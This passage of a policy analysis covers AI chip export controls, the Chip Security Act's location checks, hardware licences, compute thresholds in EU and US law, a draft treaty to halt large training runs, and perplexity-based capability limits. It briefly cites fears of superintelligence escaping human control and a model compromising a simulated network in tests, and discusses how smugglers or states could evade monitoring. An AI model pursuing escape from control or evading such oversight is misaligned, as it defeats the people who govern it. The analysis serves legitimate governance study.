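The controls apply by country of destination or headquarters, so even perfect enforcement would do little to protect against people elsewhere. An American who wants to write malicious software can buy an H200 or rent a thousand of them, and no export rule requires anyone to ask why. A criminal group in a country outside the controls can usually do the same.

Most misuse also needs far less compute than BIS regulates, as shown by the $168 attacks on a simulated company and by MegaSyn, which ran on a laptop. A rule that applies from 760 H200s is designed for companies that train or serve large models, and it would not cover someone who only uses one.

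The controls might still reduce misuse indirectly. If a shortage of chips delays China's open-weight models, it also delays the criminals who would use them and gives defenders a few more months to repair their software. But that benefit depends on other developers keeping their strong models closed. An American company that published the weights of an equally dangerous model would not violate the chip rules, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for model weights from the export-control list.

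## The Chip Security Act and chips that report their location

After an AI chip leaves its seller, BIS relies mostly on trade records, tips and occasional visits to find out where it went. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add a continuing check on AI chips abroad, possibly through signals from the chips themselves. Such a check might have quickly shown where Megaspeed's missing chips were.

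### What the bill requires

Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports. In June Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that someone exports or later transfers abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It could be any of these:

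- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that no chips are missing, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation the department considers reliable;
- location checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply;
- some other measure in software, firmware, hardware or physical security.

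The department chooses among these and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to sign a statement about its data centre in Malaysia, while a local rental company might have to accept location checks. The bill therefore allows the department to require location tracking but does not oblige it to.

Audits are the weakest option if the owner knows when they will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a smuggler could hide the evidence before inspectors arrive. Smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors replica servers, which makes this objection more credible.

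The original bill, as published by the House Select Committee on China, covered chips in the export categories 3A090 and 3A001.z. The June version would not require mechanisms on chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, or on any chip in the United States. It also exempts factories such as TSMC's that make chips for other designers. A chip already abroad would need a mechanism only if it were transferred again, so the bill would do nothing about chips already smuggled into China.

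The deadlines in the June version run from the day the bill becomes law. The last column shows when they would fall if that happened in the second half of December 2026.

| Time limit | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | The department recommends mechanisms to Congress | July 2027 |
| 270 days | It publishes a proposed rule | September 2027 |
| 1 year | It issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms | December 2027 |
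| 2 years | It assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed | December 2028 |
| 2 years after that assessment | It may require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

Rehman notes that the 2025 bill gave the department only 180 days to require the first mechanisms. The version that the House committee approved in March said the final rule must require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. In the June version, the rule "may include" this duty. This change may matter more than the change to the deadline, because a failed check is of little use if BIS doesn't hear about it.

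On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the measures in the negotiated text. The defence bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and may have changed details of the Chip Security Act too. They seem to have kept its choice of mechanisms, since *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

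### How a chip can prove where it is

A delay-based location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore. The chip contains a secret signing key, and a trusted server in Singapore has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
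2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The formula for the last step is

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, and Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal from a server in Singapore to Hong Kong and back would travel about 5,200 km, which takes at least 17.3 milliseconds. If the server receives a correctly signed reply in under 17 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hong Kong. A reply in 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 300 km of the server.

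A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and a congested network or busy processor adds more delay. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Hong Kong or from the building next door. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, because a chip at its reported location will usually reply quickly at least once. If a chip never does, BIS has a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

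The method also needs servers in the right places. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about 1 millisecond to rule China out. A signal in fibre can travel at most 100 km and back in that time, so a legitimate data centre further from the server would fail the test. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses holds a chip.

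The test depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, he could install it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which would then answer every challenge on time. If the key can't be copied, the Singapore computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, and the delay would show that the chip wasn't in Singapore. He couldn't record answers in advance, because each challenge is a new random number. A replica server of the kind in the smuggling allegations would fail immediately because it has no genuine key.

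Someone still has to deal with the chips that don't respond. If 1% of the 50,000 chips in a data centre are broken, switched off or under repair at any time, 500 chips won't respond. They would be worth about $15 million at $31,000 each, the average price in the shipments linked to Alice Huang. A patient smuggler could hide a theft among them unless inspectors also checked the repair records. The alarm mainly helps the government stop the next shipment to the same buyer, because it can't recover a chip that has already reached China. Stopping that shipment would require officials to act on the alarm faster than they did with Megaspeed.

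### Licences, connection limits and workload reports

Some researchers want to build limits on use into the hardware. An expiring licence would let a chip perform a set number of operations, after which it would stop until its owner loaded a new licence signed by the issuer. An H200 running at full speed performs about 5 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so a licence for that many would give a smuggler at most a month's use at that speed. This would punish diversion automatically, even where no court could reach the offender.

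Another proposal would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips. This would obstruct large training runs, in which chips communicate constantly, but would not affect most small users. Developers might get around the limit by finding better ways to train over slow connections.

Chips or data centres could also report their workload, for example by counting operations or identifying which jobs look like AI training. These reports could reveal a large training run on chips that have never left their approved building.

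Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Most of those ready now need no new hardware. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can roughly indicate a building's activity. In one set of tests, software used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

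That accuracy is less impressive if training runs are rare. Suppose that one job in 100 is a training run and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five in six of its alarms would be false. Researchers also haven't systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work. Ansari thinks it can be deployed only where the data centre cooperates, and expects that making it resist evasion will take more engineering.

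Licences that expire based on the number of operations a chip performs would need on-chip metering, which still requires research and development. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults and can be manipulated through the chip's firmware. Ansari describes two sturdier designs. One scatters up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each able to block essential functions. Each circuit would use under 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The other design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but the whole system fails if someone breaks into the enclosure, and nobody has established how much it would slow the chip down.

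Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they started in January 2027, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, other countries may have their own sources of advanced chips and no reason to adopt American controls. Ansari also thinks designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering, because a hostile state with enough time and equipment could probably defeat any lock. Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone can inspect the chip, so an unattended chip in a hostile country would still need a lock that withstands attack.

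### The argument with the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) recounts a November report in MIT Technology Review that when Foster raised technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he also said the company put nothing in writing.

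Nvidia's conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than that. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and chips are harder to track when a smuggler physically controls the server than when a customer cooperates. Still, the bill accepts audits and asks only for techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so the claim that it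 is infeasible was always weak.

The industry also no longer denies that chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Cost is a more serious objection. The signals are tiny messages and would probably add little expense, but companies would also have to protect the keys, run trusted servers and investigate chips that stop reporting. The June version requires the department to analyse the costs before it recommends any mechanism.

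The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers might use the mechanism to locate or even disable chips, including those of American allies. The risk depends on the mechanism. A chip that can only sign a random number gives hackers little to exploit, but a system that issues expiring licences would be an attractive target, because anyone who stole the issuer's key could grant smugglers unlimited licences.

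Nvidia summarizes its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text explicitly forbids such features. This overstates the June version, which provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The bill also leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact, so a later administration might try to require a kill switch under another law.

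Industry groups fear that tracking will drive foreign customers away. Supporters expect the opposite, because BIS could approve more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it could see that the chips stayed there. Companies there might gladly accept a location check in exchange for faster approval. The bill does not promise faster approval and only asks the department to recommend possible changes to the export rules. If tracking hurts American companies badly enough, the department can waive the requirement under certain conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

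### Control over other countries' computers

A location check can protect the privacy of a data centre's customers fairly well, since it reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is, but nothing about the data the chip is processing. The June version would also allow the department to keep a more sensitive record, a list of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman wants the list to be compulsory because it would help investigators. The list would also show the US government, and anyone who stole it, how much AI computing power each ally has and who uses it. The bill directs the department to be flexible where foreign privacy laws conflict with its rules, but foreign buyers would have to trust the department to do so.

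Expiring licences would require far more trust, because a government that controlled them could shut down a foreign hospital's computers during a trade dispute, or threaten to. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave foreign customers a reason to worry. Buyers can now keep using installed chips whatever Washington decides. Licences would remove that protection, and some buyers would probably prefer a slower Chinese chip that Washington could not switch off. Beijing already portrays the American measures as a danger to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

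A government could reduce the danger by sharing control of the licences with the buyers' governments, so that neither side could shut down chips on its own. But a buyer's government that tolerated smuggling could also block a justified shutdown.

### Who is using the chip, and for what

Location checks would make it harder to divert chips to China through an approved country. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* says smugglers consistently use this method. GeoComply would benefit from a legal requirement for location checks, but prosecutors in Singapore and the United States describe the same pattern.

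A chip in Malaysia will pass every location check even if a developer in Beijing is renting it over the network. The remote-access rule that took effect in November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore relies on data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. A front company can lie about its owners, and location checks won't reveal the lie because the servers haven't moved.

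The same rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users. So whether a Chinese company's rental needs a licence can depend on what the chips are doing, which their location does not reveal. Billing records and workload classifiers can help, but only if the data centre shares them and the customer does not disguise the work.

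Even a reliable workload report would have limited value against misuse. It might distinguish training from inference, but a model used to find software flaws for repair performs much the same operations as one used to find flaws to exploit. If a criminal rented an approved chip in an approved country to run an open-weight model, the chip would pass every location check the bill could require.

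## Limits on training compute, from statutes to a proposed treaty

Export licences and location checks determine who may hold AI chips and where, while training-compute thresholds apply to how developers use them. A threshold can either impose legal duties on a developer whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP or prohibit the run. The European Union, California and New York have thresholds that impose duties. No country prohibits training above a given size, but researchers have drafted a treaty that would.

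### Thresholds that decide who has duties

| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
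| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer running 10,000 H100 chips at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers would reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days and the American one in about four months. Few companies can afford this, so the laws affect almost no one else.

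Exceeding the EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The company can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers equally capable. California and New York have no such discretion, which makes their laws more predictable but less likely to cover a small, dangerous model.

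Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps the older bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. Both American laws also set small fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

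None of the three laws limits the size of a training run. They mainly give governments information, which could help officials decide when to use stronger powers, such as the export order against Anthropic.

Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. This makes it hard for legislators to regulate dangerous models directly, as they would presumably prefer. But developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start. Belfield suggests that governments could later require a risk assessment before each of the largest runs, and eventually official approval, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

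A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less compute. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing the new threshold. When a model matches an older one on a broad set of tests but took less compute to train, the regulator would lower the threshold. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP did as well as one trained with 10²⁶, the threshold would fall to a fifth of its previous level. The lower threshold would cover more developers, including some with less money for lawyers.

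### A treaty to forbid large training runs

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is far stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control. They say a halt would also reduce misuse, so people who don't share that fear might still support it.

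The draft has these main rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or train an existing model further with more than 10²³.
- For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared data centre that inspectors can monitor. Countries have 120 days to move their chips there.
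- Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they can't monitor has to stop making them.
- Governments monitor or ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the 10²⁴ cap in about 28 hours. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But progress in general-purpose models would largely stop, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this large loss of lawful use because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

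The limit of 16 chips is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running at half speed, they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored owner could train small models but could not quickly exceed the cap. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies only above 12 million TPP, about 47 times the computing power of 16 H100s.

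The United States and China would run the treaty together through an executive council, which other powerful states could join. Each council member could veto any decision. The treaty would use export controls to encourage countries to join. Countries in the treaty could buy AI chips under supervision, while those outside it would generally be refused both chips and the machines for making them.

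Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the proposed treaty. They suggest that the governments start by exchanging information and add restrictions as political support grows.

### Detecting a secret project

Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit of 16 is well below that, so foreign governments would have to rely heavily on each country's own police to find the smaller sites.

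A government that wanted to cheat might tell its police not to look for violations. If it hid 1,000 H100s and ran them at half speed, it could reach the cap in 12 days and, in a year, train a model with about 30 times the permitted compute. That would be a serious violation, but it would still use far less compute than a run at the limits of present technology.

The draft would require a country to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Both would continue to use satellites and spies, and a veto would itself alarm the other side. The treaty would also offer asylum to people who report a secret project and to their families.

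Rival powers have agreed to inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. It came into force in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. Inspections don't guarantee compliance, but they make a secret programme much harder to run because foreign inspectors can demand access to suspected sites.

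Some of the technology the treaty would need doesn't exist yet. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate physical inspections and monitoring at data centres as ready to use. They consider monitoring through the chip's own hardware far from ready because it has no working prototypes. Until it is ready, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres, including some military ones. If they couldn't tell whether a centre was training a forbidden model, the treaty would require the centre to switch off its AI chips. The treaty might therefore also stop a great deal of harmless use in its early years.

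The same paper considers a simpler alternative, a worldwide pause in making AI chips. Rival governments could verify that a factory had closed from satellite images and electricity use, without knowing how any chip was being used. The pause would leave existing chips available for training, so it would work best if governments adopted it before anyone had enough chips to build a dangerous model.

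If a country violated the treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They might go on to sabotage or, in an extreme case, military force. A threat of force against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Why stop before training

Training needs far more chips than running the finished model. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 150 clusters of 100,000 chips or 1,500 clusters of 10,000. If eight chips can run a dangerous model, inspectors could have almost 1.9 million clusters to watch.

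Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a suspicious rival. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, since they spread the model over many chips and save intermediate versions. Deletion would also be pointless if the developer had already published the weights.

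Rules on training are therefore less intrusive than rules on inference. Before a dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and let people use AI freely. Once one exists, they would have to check what people were asking their models to do, or prove that each machine was running only approved models. Barnett thinks governments should act early because this would be so difficult, even though nobody knows exactly at what point models become dangerous.

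It may already be too late to rely on a training cap alone to prevent hacking with AI. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. A cap adopted now would not remove that model. OpenAI still controls access to it, so the company's safeguards and keeping the model's weights secret would matter more than any limit on the next training run.

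A cap could still prevent other developers from training similar models, if that required more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also prevent the creation of models with more dangerous capabilities, for example in biology. The case for acting before training thus depends on the danger, and is strongest for capabilities that no model has yet.

### How efficiency erodes the cap

The treaty's cap counts FLOP, but the amount of FLOP needed for a given capability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needs R times the cap, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the model comes under the cap after

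t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g) years

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train, or 1,000 times the cap. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, developers could train the model within the cap after ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3), or 6.3 years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, they could do so after 1.7 years.

A secret project could succeed sooner because it would ignore the cap. The hidden site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the requirement would only have to fall by a factor of 32. The table also includes a slower rate of 1.2 times a year, which might result from a successful research ban.

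| Efficiency gain per year | Model comes under the cap | Hidden site could train it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | After 38 years | After 19 years |
| 3 times | After 6.3 years | After 3.2 years |
| 60 times | After 1.7 years | After 10 months |

These figures assume no new chips at the hidden site and steady progress, but real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. That was about two years' worth of gains at the slower historical rate, and it came with little warning.

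The treaty's technical body could lower the cap every year to keep up, but it would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. If that limit fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors might then have to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt would be feasible and think would be wrong.

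This is why they want to restrict research, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Their draft would forbid people to do, fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people regularly and notice if several of them disappeared to work in a secret laboratory.

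A research ban is the weakest part of the plan, partly because a small group with ordinary computers, and no factory, might find an idea that matters. Barnett also warns that restricting human researchers will do much less once AI can carry out the research itself. In the United States, the ban would also face a constitutional challenge. The country already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that violates freedom of speech.

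### Distributed training and longer inference

Developers might also avoid the limits through distributed training, which splits a training run among many small sites. Splitting a run usually wastes some of the chips' capacity because chips exchange data much more slowly over the internet than within one building, but researchers at large and small companies are reducing the loss.

A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would each be too small to need monitoring. If slow connections halved their output, together they could still reach the cap in about two weeks. The treaty would forbid this, since it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would have to discover that 100 apparently separate owners were cooperating. Howard's objection that volunteers could pool their gaming computers was therefore reasonable, though pooling slower machines over home connections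 would be much harder.

Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, because a large model may not fit in limited memory. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the organisers. All of these, except perhaps the memory limit, would involve watching many more innocent people.

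A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it run for longer. Suppose a model finds a way into a network in 5% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 60 of them has a 95% chance of at least one success, without any further training. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, where the user can easily tell whether one succeeded. They are less useful for designing a pathogen, because each attempt has to be tested in a laboratory.

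Inspectors at large data centres could still notice the extra running time if it takes thousands of chips. If it takes only a few, a limit on training does not help, and the remaining options are a rule on inference or a rule on the act itself.

### How long a dangerous capability stays closed

A government that waited until a model proved dangerous would have little time to stop others from building one like it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models at the start of December 2026, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

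These are general scores, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Still, three months is very little time to negotiate a treaty, though defenders can repair a lot of software in that time if the developer of the closed model gives them early access.

The short gap also weakens the case for one country acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kimi is a Chinese model, so Raschka's figure suggests that a pause would now gain less, unless the American companies' unreleased models are much further ahead. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, so the treaty needs nearly every country that could train such a model to join.

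### Whether compute measures danger

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere at the time. One of her examples is that Aya 23, a model from her laboratory with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, an earlier language model with 176 billion. Better data, further training and longer inference can all improve a model without much effect on the training compute that the law counts.

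She concludes that current compute thresholds are likely to fail. If governments keep them, she recommends adjusting the threshold as the field advances so that it covers, for example, only the largest models trained in a given year. She also recommends combining compute with other signs of risk.

The objection is strongest for capabilities that need little compute, such as MegaSyn's, which no threshold in these laws or the treaty would have covered. Compute is a better guide for large general models, because a developer that uses the same methods with ten times the compute will usually get a more capable model. Comparisons between models from different years, like BLOOM and Aya, show that a threshold needs revision over time, but they don't show that compute is a useless guide within a single year.

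Setting the threshold wrongly would also have different consequences under the EU's law and the treaty. If the EU's threshold is too low, a harmless model gets some extra tests and paperwork. If it is too high, a dangerous model avoids them, though the Commission can still designate it. Under the treaty, a threshold that is too low would ban useful technology altogether. Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider a threshold that is too high fatal. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

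Training compute can be a fairly poor measure of danger and still be adequate for a statute that uses it only to decide whom to examine. To justify a prohibition based on compute, governments would need a much better measure or a much stronger belief in the danger.

### Resilience and the comparison with nuclear weapons

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the whole approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call it non-proliferation, after the policy of limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. They argue that it can't be enforced for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They also argue that it would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have advanced AI. If everyone depended on those organisations' models, a flaw in one could affect all its users at once.

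They would put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would strengthen existing filters and other protections, which work whether or not AI wrote the message. This has a practical advantage over any treaty because a country can start by itself and benefit even if its forecasts about AI are wrong.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may always be cheaper than defending against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. For example, models that can attack hospitals and power companies may arrive before those organisations have secure software.

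Both sides have a point, but the strength of each case depends on the danger. Resilience works better against hacking than against a new disease, because software patches arrive much faster than vaccines.

The worry about concentrated power applies most clearly to a licensing system, which lets a few companies build models that others may not. The treaty would forbid everyone from doing the largest training runs, so it would not give any company a monopoly on new models, but it would give the United States and China a veto over other countries' computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they expect power to be more concentrated without a treaty, in which case perhaps one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

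Belfield gives a reason to be less pessimistic about enforcement than Narayanan and Kapoor are. Exporting countries already coordinate their controls on equipment for nuclear programmes, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, so governments that can monitor nuclear suppliers should be able to monitor chip factories too. Belfield would let a country import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI.

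This is a good argument that governments can track new chips, but it is much weaker for models, which, unlike enriched uranium, can be downloaded. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or distributed training worked well. The American experience with chip smuggling also shows that having few manufacturers does not guarantee control over resellers.

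Nuclear controls have a mixed record even for physical goods. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea joined and later left. Most experts still credit the treaty with keeping down the number of nuclear states. Four failures in half a century may be acceptable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues cannot accept even one failure because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. An imperfect treaty would be easier to defend for a government that mainly wants to make misuse rarer.

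### Limits on what models can do

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to discuss limits based on measured ability. On 30 November OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

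Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Developers calculate perplexity at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before, and at each word it gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

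loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. If a better model gave it 1 in 4, its perplexity would be 4. A lower number means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a floor that perplexity may not go below. (In practice models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

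The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it accounts for training efficiency. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the model gets under a FLOP cap but is no closer to meeting a perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator at METR, a group that tests AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right but considers it much better than compute for this reason.

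Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, a model learns to write programs and solve scientific problems as developers reward it for good results. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on perplexity would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

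Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate this gap by comparing open-weight models with the same perplexity but different release dates. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity limit. He treats this as the most that a limit could slow progress, since developers would put more effort into the other stages once pretraining could not advance.

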